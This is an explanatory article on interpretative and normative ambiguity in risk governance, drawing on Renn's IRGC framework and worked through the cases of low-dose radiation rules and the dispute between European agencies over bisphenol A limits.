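# Interpretative and Normative Ambiguity in Risk Governance

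## What risk governance is and what it means by ambiguity

Risk governance is the way a society identifies, judges and manages risks, through its government as well as companies, scientists, campaign groups and citizens. Scholars of the subject use "ambiguity" in a special sense, for disputes that continue after everybody has accepted the risk assessors' results. Klinke and Renn (2006), in *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance*, give the example of pesticide residues in food. Most analysts agree that the residues pose an extremely low risk to health, but many people demand strict regulation.

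More toxicology would probably not end this argument. A new study might lower the estimate further or narrow its margin of error, and a person who wants the residues out of food could accept every figure in it. Someone who objects to eating a chemical they did not choose, or to growers benefiting while shoppers bear the risk, is not mistaken about the size of the risk. Klinke and Renn believe that most scientific disputes over risk are like this. They write that experts seldom disagree about the emission data and far more often about whether an emission of that size is a serious threat to people or the environment. They give no count to support "most", and anyone who has followed a dispute over a dose-response curve may doubt it, but disputes of the kind they describe are common enough to need a name.

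Renn distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity. In *interpretative ambiguity*, people interpret the same result differently. For example, one toxicologist might see a change in the blood as early damage, while another might see it as the body's normal response. In *normative ambiguity*, people disagree about whether a risk is tolerable, given who bears it, who gains from it and what rights it affects. The pesticide dispute looks mostly normative, although Klinke and Renn do not classify it as either.

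### The IRGC and its framework

The terms "interpretative ambiguity" and "normative ambiguity" come from a white paper that Ortwin Renn, a sociologist at the University of Stuttgart, wrote in 2005 for the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC). The IRGC was a nonprofit foundation that opened in Geneva in 2003 with help from the Swiss government. Morgan, Florin and colleagues (2025), in *The International Risk Governance Council*, trace it to informal talks at the Engelberg Forum in Switzerland, where a small group of business, government and academic leaders came to think that "management" and "control" were too narrow for many risks. This is an insiders' history, since Granger Morgan chaired the council's scientific committee, Marie-Valentine Florin ran its secretariat, and Renn is a co-author. Swiss federal agencies funded the council, as did companies including the reinsurer Swiss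 Re and the power company Électricité de France. The council moved to EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, in 2012 and closed in 2023 after trouble finding other funders. By then, Klinke and Renn had published their own revision of its framework.

In *White Paper on Risk Governance*, a reprint of the 2005 text, Renn (2008) defines risk governance as all the actors, rules, conventions, processes and mechanisms that shape how people collect, analyse and communicate information about a risk and how they decide what to do about it. A ministry is only one of these actors. Renn thinks this broad view matters most where no single authority can take a binding decision, as with carbon dioxide, which many countries emit. By "risk" he means an uncertain consequence of an event or activity for something that people value. A "hazard" is a thing's inherent potential for harm. A virus is hazardous,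 for example, but it poses little risk to a vaccinated population. Because the definition of risk includes values, a consequence that affects nothing people care about is not a risk.

The framework has four steps, with communication throughout. In *pre-assessment*, the people involved settle what to treat as a risk and agree on scientific conventions, such as what will count as an adverse effect. Their concerns may differ widely at first, as when consumers worry about every artificial food additive and manufacturers worry about germs that multiply because customers store food badly. In *appraisal*, natural scientists and engineers estimate the physical harm, while social scientists study people's worries about the risk and the economic or political effects that might follow. The third step, *characterisation and evaluation*, is to judge whether the risk is tolerable. Characterisation collects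 the evidence for that judgement, and evaluation brings in the values. In *management*, the responsible bodies choose measures to avoid, reduce or transfer the risk, and carry them out. IRGC (2017) counts communication as a fifth phase, but on its website IRGC treats it as part of every step, which fits Renn's own account better. The order of the steps is loose, and in a crisis managers may have to act before anybody has assessed anything.

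### Complexity, uncertainty and ambiguity

Renn names three difficulties that can trouble an assessment, and he wants assessors to describe how much of each they face.

*Complexity* is the difficulty of identifying and quantifying the causal links between many possible causes and a particular effect. For example, it is hard to trace illness to particular pollutants in city air because residents breathe several at once, one may strengthen the effect of another, illness may take decades to appear, and smoking or diet may obscure any pattern. Good enough models can in principle resolve much of this difficulty.

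*Uncertainty* is missing, weak or inherently limited knowledge about whether and how harm will occur. It is often what remains when scientists have untangled only part of a complex problem, but simple processes can be uncertain too. Geologists understand why earthquakes happen and still cannot say when the next one will come. Renn breaks uncertainty into five components:

- differences in vulnerability between one target and another;
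- errors in modelling, as when toxicologists extrapolate from animals to humans or from large doses to small ones;
- random events;
- the limits of a model that can include only so many variables;
- plain ignorance.

He classes differences in vulnerability and modelling errors as "epistemic", meaning that research can reduce them, and the rest as "aleatory", meaning that research can describe them to some extent but cannot remove them. This is a little odd, because many risk analysts would do nearly the reverse, treating variation between individuals as the textbook aleatory case and ignorance as the textbook epistemic one. His larger point, that research can reduce some uncertainty but not all of it, still holds. IRGC (2017) uses different examples, critical infrastructure for complexity and synthetic biology for uncertainty.

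*Ambiguity* exists when assessment results that all sides accept allow several meaningful and legitimate interpretations. In Renn's example, an experiment shows that electromagnetic radiation makes the neurons in people's brains more active. People can accept this measurement and still disagree about whether the extra activity harms the subjects or is merely a response with no effect on their health.

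The word "accept" in that definition excludes disputes over whether a study is sound, which are ordinary disputes about evidence. The word "legitimate" excludes plain misreadings, such as assuming that a doubled risk is large without asking what it doubled from. Deciding which interpretations are legitimate is harder than it looks. Renn, who puts "legitimate" in quotation marks, includes the range of such interpretations in what assessors should compile when they characterise a risk. Experts therefore make the first decision about which interpretations deserve consideration, even in disputes they cannot settle.

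Decision theorists use "ambiguity" differently, to describe a choice in which the probabilities are unknown, such as a bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn whose mix of colours is undisclosed. Renn warns of the confusion in a footnote, noting that some analysts use the word for an inability to estimate probabilities and others for conflicting goals among participants in a decision.

He also stresses that complexity, uncertainty and ambiguity are features of what people know about a hazard, not of the hazard itself. His reason is that risks are mental constructions. A person can count the trees or houses in a town but not the risks, since one resident may see a risk where another sees an act of God and a third sees an opportunity. The harm is real when it occurs, but the risk is a forecast of that harm, and some forecasts are very hard to check. Statisticians can soon check their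 estimates for car accidents, which are frequent and have obvious causes, but for a rare event they would in theory have to wait forever.

A hazard therefore has no permanent place in the scheme. The white paper uses the long-term effects of releasing genetically modified species to illustrate uncertainty, and genetically modified food to illustrate normative ambiguity. Research can also move a chemical out of the uncertain category. A single risk can rate high on one characteristic and low on another. In *Governance Requirements for Complex Risks*, a later restatement of the framework, Renn describes passive smoking as low in complexity and uncertainty but high in ambiguity, and nuclear energy as high in complexity and ambiguity but relatively low in uncertainty. Sparse or complicated evidence makes ambiguity more likely, presumably because it leaves more room for competing interpretations.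 But ample evidence does not prevent ambiguity, as passive smoking shows, and Renn writes that "more knowledge does not necessarily lessen ambiguity".

This last point strains the claim that all three terms describe a state of knowledge. If scientists know how passive smoking harms people and a country still argues over whether to ban smoking in bars, it is hard to say what knowledge is missing. In Renn's restatement, the three difficulties result "from a lack of knowledge and/or competing knowledge claims", which fits the brain experiment well but the smoking ban rather badly. One could stretch "knowledge" to cover a society's settled view of what it will tolerate, but it seems simpler to say that normative ambiguity describes whether people agree, and that it is listed with uncertainty because both can stop an assessment from leading straight to a decision.

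Renn uses this classification to decide how to handle a risk. Regulators can manage a simple risk routinely, while a complex risk calls for experts, an uncertain one for precaution, and an ambiguous one for wide public discussion.

### Acceptable, tolerable and intolerable risk

People who argue about whether a risk is tolerable may mean different things by the word. Renn distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable", a near synonym in everyday English, by whether the risk still needs to be reduced. A risk is *acceptable* if it is so low that no further effort to reduce it is necessary. It is *tolerable* if the activity behind it is worth pursuing for its benefits but the risk should be reduced within reasonable limits, a standard that regulators abbreviate as ALARP, "as low as reasonably possible". It is *intolerable* if nobody should take it whatever the benefit, so the responsible bodies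 must abandon or replace its source.

The terms apply to natural hazards too. Although people cannot prevent earthquakes, they decide where and how strongly to build, and a town can judge whether the risk that remains under its present building code is one it should live with. When the hazard itself cannot be removed, responding to an intolerable risk means moving people out of its way or making them less vulnerable.

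The three classes are usually shown in a traffic light diagram, a chart with the probability of harm on the vertical axis and the extent of the consequences on the horizontal axis. The area near the corner where harm is both very unlikely and slight is green, for acceptable. The far corner, where catastrophe is likely, is red, for intolerable. Between them is a yellow band (amber in Renn's later version) for risks that are tolerable if someone works to reduce them. Assessors place a risk on the chart according to their estimates, and its colour indicates the response. Green risks can be left to private actors, who may insure against them or reduce them further. Red risks call for prohibition or substitution. Public risk managers spend most of their effort on yellow risks and on risks whose colour is in dispute.

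Renn calls drawing the two boundaries one of the hardest tasks in risk governance. Britain's Health and Safety Executive developed a procedure for chemicals that compares one risk with another. The Swiss canton of Basle County instead held a round table of industry representatives, administrators, county officials, environmentalists and neighbourhood groups, led by a professional mediator. Consensus was hard to reach. According to *Governance Requirements for Complex Risks*, the parties finally agreed on boundaries that would hold only for a limited time, on the understanding that the standards would tighten as better ways to reduce the risk appeared. This suggests that people who cannot agree on a principle may still agree on a temporary boundary.

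The chart has no axis for disagreement, but it helps show what each kind of ambiguity does. Interpretative ambiguity arises when assessors lack a common view of which effects count as harm. If they cannot decide whether extra brain activity is an injury, they cannot say how far along the horizontal axis the risk belongs, however good their measurements are. The pesticide case shows normative ambiguity. The risk's position is fairly clear, low on both axes, but some people would shrink the green zone until the residues fell outside it. Others might reject the chart altogether because probability and damage leave out what they object to, such as never having had a choice.

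Klinke and Renn have some sympathy with that last complaint. In their 2006 article the green zone, which they call the "normal area", contains only risks that are small, well understood, reversible and limited in reach. A risk can therefore fall outside it because the damage would spread or last, or because nobody can estimate it with any confidence. They draw on criteria from a German government advisory council, including how far damage spreads, how long it persists, whether it is reversible and how likely it is to cause social conflict. The two-axis chart that most people know is a simplification of this scheme.

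### Where the term comes from

The history of the term also begins with that advisory council, the German Advisory Council on Global Change. Renn sat on it in the late 1990s and Andreas Klinke worked for it as a researcher. Together they turned its approach into a working paper for a technology assessment academy in Stuttgart. *Prometheus Unbound* (Klinke and Renn, 1999) sorts risks into six classes with names from Greek myth. Two of these are Damocles, for unlikely disasters such as a nuclear accident, and Medusa, for innovations that frighten people although experts consider damage unlikely and its extent small. The preface distinguishes three styles of management: classic risk management for avoiding and reducing risks, uncertainty management for precaution and early warning, and "ambiguity management" for conflicts among experts and between experts and social groups.

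The terminology was not yet settled. In the body of the paper, the three styles become "science-based", "precautionary" and "discursive" strategies, and "ambiguity" describes myths at one point and the general state of opinion about technology at another. More importantly, the preface classifies conflicts by who is arguing, experts with each other or experts with the public, whereas the later division classifies them by what they are arguing about. These classifications do not match, since two toxicologists can agree on every reading of the data and still disagree about fairness, and a citizen with no training can reasonably ask whether a measured change in the body is really harmful.

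Klinke and Renn published their scheme in a 2002 *Risk Analysis* article whose subtitle refers to "risk-based, precaution-based and discourse-based management". Renn's white paper cites that article when proposing that assessors characterise their knowledge by complexity, uncertainty and ambiguity, and the 2006 article cites it for the same list. According to the 2006 article, ambiguity arises when people read the same factual claim differently, or when they apply norms differently in judging how good or bad a situation is. These match the kinds later labelled interpretative and normative ambiguity. Klinke and Renn add that in both cases the parties differ in the criteria or norms by which they judge, which makes the two kinds more alike than those labels suggest.

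The 2005 white paper uses the labels "interpretative" and "normative", and Renn has since dated the term "ambiguity", in this sense, to the IRGC framework of that year. That date is right for the definition and the two labels, but the word itself was already in the 1999 preface. The white paper describes ambiguity as the result of divergent perspectives on the justification, severity or wider meaning of a threat, a description it takes from a 2003 work by Andy Stirling, a British scholar of science policy. Confusingly, the footnote that warns readers about other uses of the word cites the same work as an example of ambiguity in the sense of unknown probabilities.

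In his restatement, *Governance Requirements for Complex Risks*, Renn keeps both kinds of ambiguity but uses the term "sociopolitical ambiguity". He also broadens interpretative ambiguity to cover differing interpretations by lay people as well as experts. Lay people, he says, judge a risk partly by how familiar it is, whether they or an institution they trust can control it, and who is to blame for it. Some of these considerations look more like values than interpretations of a result, which makes the two kinds harder to tell apart than they were in 2005.

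Researchers in neighbouring fields came to use "ambiguity" more broadly. According to *Operationalizing ambiguity in sustainability science*, uncertainty researchers first applied the term to people's different interpretations of numbers, which is close to Renn's interpretative ambiguity. Art Dewulf and Robbert Biesbroek later broadened it to conflicts between fundamentally different ways of framing an issue. Under their definition, the parties need not accept any common result. Suppose one person sees genetically modified crops as a question of toxicology, and another sees them as a question of farmers' dependence on a few large suppliers. Dewulf and Biesbroek would already call this ambiguity. In the IRGC framework, the two would first have to settle during pre-assessment what the assessment will cover, and ambiguity in Renn's 2005 sense would arise only once there was an assessment they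 both accepted.

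## Interpretative ambiguity and rival readings of one result

In the 2005 white paper, Renn defines interpretative ambiguity as "different interpretations of an identical assessment result". The only case he works through is the experiment on electromagnetic radiation, where people agree that brain activity rises but disagree about whether the rise is an injury. He contrasts this with arguments over methods, measurements or dose-response functions (the curves that relate dose to effect), in which people have not yet agreed on what the result is.

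Later in the same text he gives a looser definition, "ambiguity on evidence but not on values", which would cover almost any scientific dispute. Two seismologists who calculate different odds of an earthquake may share all their values, but they are not interpreting the same result. The stricter definition is more useful, though the looser one may explain why his list of highly ambiguous cases includes low doses of radiation and traces of DNA-damaging chemicals alongside food supplements and the hormone treatment of cattle.

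### Where rival readings come from

Many disputes are about which effects count as adverse. Bodies respond to nearly everything, and most responses do no damage. Certain drugs, for example, enlarge rats' livers because the liver makes more of the enzymes that break the drug down. Given the same slides and organ weights, one pathologist may record the enlarged liver as early toxicity and another may record it as a healthy liver responding normally.

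Readers also differ over how far they can extrapolate from a finding. When a study uses mice, somebody has to decide what the result implies for people. Inferring illness from early signs requires a similar judgment. Toxicologists call a disease or other final outcome, such as a heart attack, an *apical* endpoint, and a measurable change on the way to it, such as high cholesterol, an *intermediate* endpoint. Where the link between the two is as well established as it is for cholesterol, few people mind which one a study measured. For newer markers, the link may be plausible but have little evidence behind it.

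The choice of baseline can make the same number look trivial or serious. According to Scientific American's *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, a flight across the United States exposes a passenger to about 3.5 millirem of radiation, while the average American receives about 620 millirem a year from all sources. The flight adds roughly half a per cent to that yearly dose. Someone who compares flying with staying at home, and multiplies the extra dose by the number of passengers, may see a small but real burden of disease.

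Finally, people may focus on different outcomes. Suppose a trial finds that a food supplement prevents some colds and slightly raises blood pressure. A reader interested in infections will call this good news, but a cardiologist may not.

### A two-step test

These sources of disagreement overlap with ordinary scientific ignorance. The first step in telling them apart is to ask whether the people in a dispute would still disagree if they all accepted the same findings and the same verdict on how well each study was done. If they would not, their dispute was about whether to believe a study.

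If the dispute remains, the second step is to ask whether a feasible study would end it. If it would, the dispute probably comes from uncertainty, since the parties lack a fact and would agree once they had it. If they would interpret the new study as differently as the old one, the dispute is probably interpretative.

Renn's example of the brain experiment is partly a case of uncertainty, because more evidence could settle some of the disagreement. Researchers could follow exposed people for twenty years and record headaches, memory problems and tumours. If the exposed group fell ill more often than a comparable unexposed group, hardly anyone would still call the extra brain activity harmless. Interpretative ambiguity remains if the exposed people stay well and somebody still maintains that a lasting change in how a brain works is an injury, whether or not the person notices it. Some would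 call that a value judgement, which would blur the line between interpretative and normative ambiguity.

The word "feasible" needs some care because a study may fail to end a dispute for two reasons. Its result might change nobody's mind, or the study might be too large, too slow or too cruel to carry out. In the second case, the parties still lack a fact and face a lasting uncertainty. One can distinguish the two cases by asking what each side would conclude if it had the missing fact.

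### Low-dose radiation

Ionising radiation, such as X-rays, carries enough energy to knock electrons out of atoms and damage DNA. Nobody disputes that high doses cause cancer. At low doses, any extra cancers are too few to stand out among the many that occur anyway, so regulators extrapolate from high-dose data. The *linear no-threshold model* (LNT) does this with a straight line down to zero dose. Under this model, if a certain dose gives cancer to one person in 100, a tenth of that dose gives it to one in 1,000, and no dose is entirely safe. Critics think that the line should bend, or that there is no risk below some threshold.

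A little arithmetic explains why the argument has lasted so long. To compare cancer rates in an exposed and an unexposed group, a researcher needs roughly

n = 15.7 × p(1 − p) / d²

people in each group, where p is the usual rate of cancer and d is the increase to detect. (The 15.7 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the conventional 5% level of significance.) Suppose 40% of people get cancer at some point in their lives. To detect an increase of one percentage point, the researcher must follow about 38,000 people in each group. To detect a tenth of a point, the number is about 3.8 million, all of them followed for life and otherwise alike in smoking, diet and medical care. A dose ten times smaller thus calls for a study a hundred times larger.

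The dispute passes the first step of the test, since people who accept the same high-dose data draw different lines below it. No feasible study of human beings would end the argument over the shape of the curve, but knowing how many cancers a given low dose causes would. The dispute is therefore largely a matter of uncertainty, and Renn's scheme supports this reading. He counts modelling error as a component of uncertainty and names extrapolation from large doses to small ones as a source of it. His examples of high uncertainty include pollutants whose effects are too slight to reach statistical significance.

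If cells repaired all the DNA damage from a small dose and left no trace, people might reasonably disagree about whether the dose had done harm. This interpretative question has played little part in the recent American debate. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors and the use of radioactive materials, to reconsider its reliance on the linear no-threshold (LNT) model and the rule that operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that the order described the model as lacking a "sound scientific basis".

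The NRC's proposal, released on 1 July 2026, went only part of the way. It kept the linear model because, in the NRC's words quoted by Scientific American, "no consensus-supported, regulation ready alternative model" existed. It also left the main dose limits for workers and the public unchanged, although the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* mentions higher limits for effluents. But it proposed to drop ALARA, which the Department of Energy had already removed from its own rules. McDermott (2026) explains in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* that a "graded approach" would replace ALARA, with stricter precautions as workers' potential doses approach the limit. The public could comment until 31 August, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), and AIP reported that the final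 rules would come in November.

The NRC's reason for keeping the model concerns the state of the evidence, and it leaves room for a better-supported curve should one appear. That is how people usually talk about uncertainty. Its critics do not quarrel with it over the curve either. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) objects that the commission confirmed the science behind LNT and weakened the protections anyway. This is an argument about how much effort to spend on reducing a risk that both sides estimate in the same way, which makes it normative. (The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the commission was "just removing the ambiguity", but by this he meant unclear wording.)

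### Bisphenol A

Bisphenol A (BPA) is used to make hard polycarbonate plastic and the epoxy resin that lines food cans, and traces of it pass into food. In 2015 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises EU lawmakers on food risks, set a temporary *tolerable daily intake* of 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. This is the amount a person could swallow every day for life without expected harm. Toxicologists use "tolerable" differently from Renn. They don't weigh the benefits of BPA to set the figure, so an intake below it is closer to what Renn calls "acceptable".

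In 2023 EFSA lowered the limit to 0.2 nanograms. According to *PLS*, EFSA's plain-language summary of the decision, the new limit is 20,000 times lower than the old one, and Europeans' estimated intake from food in 2015 was 100 to 1,000 times higher than the new limit.

The new limit is based on a change in the immune systems of mice. Th17 cells are white blood cells that help protect the gut and other linings of the body against fungi, and doctors also find them in inflammatory diseases such as psoriasis. In a 2016 experiment, Luo and colleagues gave pregnant mice BPA in their drinking water and continued until the young were three weeks old. The offspring had a higher percentage of Th17 cells in their spleens. In the full EFSA opinion, *Re-evaluation of the risks to public health*, Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues (2023) chose this increase as the critical effect, the one used to set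 the limit.

The Committee on Toxicity's *Supplementary statement to the COT's position paper on bisphenol A (BPA)* (2026), by a group that advises the British government, sets out EFSA's calculation. EFSA estimated the dose that would raise the percentage of Th17 cells by 40%, a figure it chose based on how much the cells vary among healthy people. Its cautious estimate of that dose was 0.53 micrograms per kilogram. It multiplied this by 0.0155 to convert the mouse dose to a human one, which gave 8.2 nanograms per kilogram. It then divided by 50, the product of 2.5 for remaining differences between species, 10 for differences between people and 2 for doubts about the assessment itself. The result was 0.16 nanograms per kilogram, which rounds to 0.2.

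The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) rejected this result. The EMA has an interest in BPA because it can leach from packaging into medicines. The BfR published its own limit. The table gives the figures in nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day.

| Body and year | Figure | Effect behind the figure |
|---|---|---|
| EFSA, 2015 | 4,000 (temporary) | Kidney weight in mice |
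| EFSA, 2023 | 0.2 | Th17 cells in mice |
| EMA, 2023 | None of its own; opposed the change from 4,000 | None |
| BfR, 2023 | 200 | Sperm count in rats |
| Committee on Toxicity, 2026 | 200, adopted from the BfR | Sperm count in rats |

The US Food and Drug Administration kept a much higher figure, 5 million nanograms, in 2024. This is the highest dose at which the agency saw no harm in rodents, before applying any safety factors, so it cannot be compared directly with the other figures.

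#### Objections to the studies

Some of the objections concern the quality of the scientific work. BfR points out that Luo's mice lived in polycarbonate cages, which are made with BPA, and ate ordinary feed that nobody had tested for it. The mice probably took in more BPA than the researchers gave them, so the true dose is unknown. The method for measuring Th17 cells had not been standardized or validated and had no established positive controls. BfR also complains that EFSA, with few exceptions, reviewed only studies published between 2013 and 2018.

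BfR's sharpest criticism is about the factor of 0.0155. EFSA took it from a study that measured BPA in the blood of one or two mice for one hour after a single dose. Two other studies, which used enough animals and took measurements over 24 hours, gave quite different results. BfR thinks this choice alone made EFSA's limit 10 to 100 times too low.

None of this is interpretative ambiguity, because the parties have not accepted the same results, as the first step of the test requires. Better cages and longer blood tests would resolve most of the disagreement.

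#### Relevance to people

A second group of objections is that the finding, even if correct in mice, may not apply to humans. Mouse and human immune systems mature and regulate themselves differently, and according to BfR, the effects EFSA identified had been studied only in mice. In a large American study, rats received BPA daily from the womb until the age of two, at doses up to 125 million times EFSA's new limit. The researchers tested for more than 530 possible effects on the immune system and found no adverse ones.

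EFSA and EMA interpret this rat study differently. In their joint report explaining the disagreement, EMA (2023) cites it as evidence against immune damage at low doses. EFSA replies that the study did not investigate Th17 cells in mice. EMA responds that the findings in mice did not appear in another rodent, the rat.

Human relevance is mostly a matter of uncertainty, and both agencies treat it as a question with an answer. Researchers could measure Th17 cells in several species, using the same method and controlled doses, and could compare people with high and low exposure. These studies would be slow, and the human data would be hard to interpret because people with high exposure differ in other ways too.

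#### What counts as harm

The remaining objections come closest to what Renn meant by interpretative ambiguity. EMA does not dispute that the percentage of Th17 cells rose in mice, but it denies that the rise is an adverse effect. EFSA used a definition from the World Health Organization's chemical safety programme, under which an effect need not be apical to be adverse. It accepted a marker if the evidence as a whole indicated a causal link to disease, even if no single study had followed the whole path. EMA wanted direct evidence from the studies themselves that the marker lies on the causal path to the harm, and it looks for clinical signs or visible organ damage.

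A similar disagreement arose over a mouse experiment that found fewer ovarian follicles, the structures that contain eggs. EFSA thought this was consistent with an early end to reproductive life, which standard fertility tests would not examine. EMA, which was considering fertility instead, replied that a lower count in one mouse study does not mean impaired fertility in humans.

EFSA and BfR also drew opposite conclusions from medical treatment. EFSA took the success of drugs that block the signals made by or acting on Th17 cells, in treating chronic inflammation of the body's linings, as a sign that the cells help to cause such disease. BfR noted that drugs against Th17 cells had failed in various diseases in which the cells are more numerous, and inferred that the cells may only accompany illness. Both observations can be true, since EFSA itself conceded that the results for internal organs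 were less clear. A reader's conclusion depends on which diseases seem the better guide.

EFSA and EMA would still disagree if every result stayed fixed, so their dispute passes the first step. The second step divides the dispute, because new evidence might settle only part of it. Suppose researchers exposed mice to low doses, followed them for life and found that they developed asthma more often than unexposed mice. EMA would have much of the evidence it asked for, although it might still question whether the finding held for humans. If the mice stayed healthy, EFSA could reply that laboratory mice live in clean cages, that a raised Th17 count may tip a vulnerable person into illness, and that its definition of adversity never required disease. The agencies seem to have recognised that evidence alone would not settle the whole dispute. They concluded that they could not converge, partly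 because they "rely on different definitions of adversity".

Outside scientists have also taken sides on the definition. *The Conflict between Regulatory Agencies over the 20,000-Fold Lowering* (2024) supports EFSA and criticises regulators for relying on mid-twentieth-century test protocols. *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority* argues for protecting people on the basis of early markers of chronic disease. The Committee on Toxicity took the opposite view. It found clear evidence that BPA raises the percentage of Th17 cells in mice, but no study showing that the rise progressed to inflammatory disease at doses relevant to people.

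One can roughly estimate how much each kind of objection contributes to the thousandfold gap between EFSA and the BfR. The BfR began from a dose of 26 micrograms, the cautious estimate for reduced sperm count in one of its two rat studies. This is about 50 times EFSA's starting dose, and the difference comes from the choice of effect, so it mainly reflects the arguments about adversity and human relevance. The BfR's factors for converting animal doses to human ones ranged from 0.2 to 1.55, or 13 to 100 times EFSA's 0.0155, because the agencies disagreed about which blood studies to trust. They also allow for uncertainty in different ways, so multiplying these ratios does not give the exact gap. Still, the dispute over one hour of blood samples from a few mice contributes about as much to the gap as the dispute over what counts as harm.

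In December 2024, the EU adopted a ban on BPA in materials that touch food, without waiting for its agencies to agree. Who should settle such a dispute is a separate question from what kind of dispute it is.

### Exceedance curves

For cases where one expert tells the public there is nothing to worry about and another tells them to keep watch, Renn proposes the *loss exceedance curve*, which plots the probability that a year's losses will exceed each level. His example is earthquake damage to homes in Seattle. Analysts list possible earthquakes, estimate the probability and cost of each, and add up the probabilities of those costing more than a given sum. They can draw further curves above and below the main one to show how confident they are.

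Suppose two experts assess a smaller town. They agree that a minor earthquake, costing $10 million, has a 5% chance each year, and that a moderate one, costing $100 million, has a 1% chance. They disagree about a severe earthquake that would cost $1 billion. Expert A gives it a 0.1% chance each year, and Expert B gives it 0.5%. If at most one earthquake happens in a year, the probabilities can be added.

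| Loss in one year | Expert A: chance of exceeding it | Expert B: chance of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 6.1% | 6.5% |
| $50 million | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| $500 million | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The experts almost agree on the probability of a loss above $5 million, but their estimates for a loss above $500 million differ by a factor of five. The average yearly loss is $2.5 million by A's figures and $6.5 million by B's. The whole difference comes from the severe earthquake, so the town's officials can ask the experts why they disagree about it. Perhaps B believes that the nearby fault can rupture along its whole length, while A believes that it breaks only in sections. Geologists can dig trenches across the fault and look for traces of past ruptures. Renn says the method puts pressure on experts to state their assumptions, and here it narrows a vague disagreement to a question that research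 can address.

But the experts in this example disagree about an estimate, and everyone accepts that a collapsed house is a loss. Renn allows analysts to measure losses in dollars, deaths, illness or some other unit, which they have to choose before they can draw the curve. Suppose two toxicologists study a town where, in one year out of ten, a factory leak raises the Th17 cells of 1,000 residents by 40%. They agree on the probability and the number of residents affected, and they agree that none has become ill. The first counts a raised cell level as harm and calculates a 10% yearly chance that more than 500 people will be harmed. The second counts only illness and calculates a chance of zero.

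If the toxicologists write down their assumptions, as Renn recommends, the officials will see that the two curves differ because they use different definitions of harm. The officials will then know not to pay for another study of the leak, but they will still not know which definition to use, because both curves are calculated correctly from the same agreed facts.

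## Normative ambiguity and disputes over tolerable risk

The officials in the leaking-factory example had two correct curves and no way to tell which definition of harm to use. Even if they had settled on a definition, they would still have had to decide whether the town should live with the leak. Disagreement over that decision is normative ambiguity. In the 2005 white paper, Renn defines it as "different concepts of what can be regarded as tolerable". He says these concepts may refer to ethics, quality of life, and the distribution of risks and benefits. He later calls it ambiguity about values but not about evidence.

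Renn's clearest examples are smoking and bicycle helmets. Scientists know very well how the harm from smoking rises with the dose, yet some countries leave the decision to consumers because smoking is voluntary, while others campaign against it or ban it. Renn considers the statistics on helmets straightforward too, but many countries let cyclists decide for themselves, while others take what he calls a more paternalistic approach.

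Smoking illustrates normative ambiguity better than cycle helmet laws do, because disputes over helmet laws may be partly factual. A helmet's effect on a head in a crash is fairly well known, but researchers have long argued over whether compulsory helmets put people off cycling and so reduce how much they exercise. Two ministers who disagree about a helmet law may therefore disagree about its effects. Their dispute would be purely normative if both agreed that the law would prevent twenty deaths a year and deter nobody, but one still opposed it on the grounds that adults may risk their own heads, a position that no study of cyclists could show to be mistaken.

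### What people disagree about

The second minister's argument depends on voluntariness. People accept far more risk from things they choose and feel able to control, such as alcohol or sweets, than from food additives that are mostly harmless. An economist might call this inconsistent, since all deaths count equally, and want regulators to spend money wherever it saves the most lives. Renn writes that if people accept higher risks when they are in control, economists who prefer to treat all risks alike cannot declare that preference illegitimate. People can still disagree about which risks are voluntary. A smoker alone at home seems a clear case, but a bartender who chose to work in a smoky bar may have had no other offer.

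People also disagree about fairness, meaning who bears a risk and who gains from it. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives an example. In the late 1990s, gas in the home killed only about one person in 1.5 million each year, but the public was angry because some of the deaths occurred where landlords had avoided the cost of simple safety checks and their tenants, often young people, bore the risk. HSE responded with firm enforcement, although the average risk alone would hardly have justified it.

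Some people think that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, which others may not trade away for a larger benefit. HSE calls this an equity-based criterion and contrasts it with a utility-based one, which compares the cost of a safety measure with the value of the harm it prevents. In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million for such comparisons, so a measure that costs £5 million and would prevent one death fails a strict cost-benefit test. Under the equity-based criterion, the decision depends on how much danger the exposed person would otherwise face, and above a fixed limit no benefit to others can justify the exposure.

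According to HSE, the equity-based criterion often leads regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases, at disproportionate cost, and the utility-based criterion puts no upper bound on the risk to an individual. A limit on individual risk also leaves a loophole. If a process gives one worker a 1 in 500 chance of dying each year, a firm could rotate ten workers through the job, so that each ran a risk of 1 in 5,000, without reducing the expected number of deaths. HSE closes the loophole by assessing the risk to a hypothetical person who stays in the job for the whole period, however often the firm changes its staff.

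Philosophers describe this as a conflict between consequentialist theories, which judge an act by its total results, and theories based on rights or duties. Taebi, Kwakkel and Kermisch (2020), in *Governing climate risks in the face of normative uncertainties*, treat it as one source of uncertainty about what ought to be done, and add that duties to future people raise further difficulties. A generation that stores its nuclear waste where later engineers can retrieve it leaves them the option of making it less dangerous, but also the job of guarding it. Sealing the waste in permanently removes both the option and the job. The interests of people living a century from now may conflict with those of people living ten thousand years later, and neither group can be consulted.

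HSE moves towards stricter measures as uncertainty grows, particularly where the harm could be permanent or reach later generations. But it admits that there are no generally agreed weights for comparing, say, a child's death with an old person's, or either with a lasting injury to people not yet born.

People may accept every risk estimate and still object that the activity is unnecessary. Renn includes this objection in risk evaluation, the value-based part of judging a risk. Evaluators should ask whether society needs the source of the risk, whether a substitute exists and what other path the economy might take. Safety regulators can rarely consider such questions. HSE says that when it considers whether a railway should invest in safety, it cannot ask whether the money would do more good in the health service, because that is a question for the government. A hearing about railway signals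 will therefore do little to satisfy a citizen who thinks the government has chosen the wrong kind of transport.

### The values behind numerical limits

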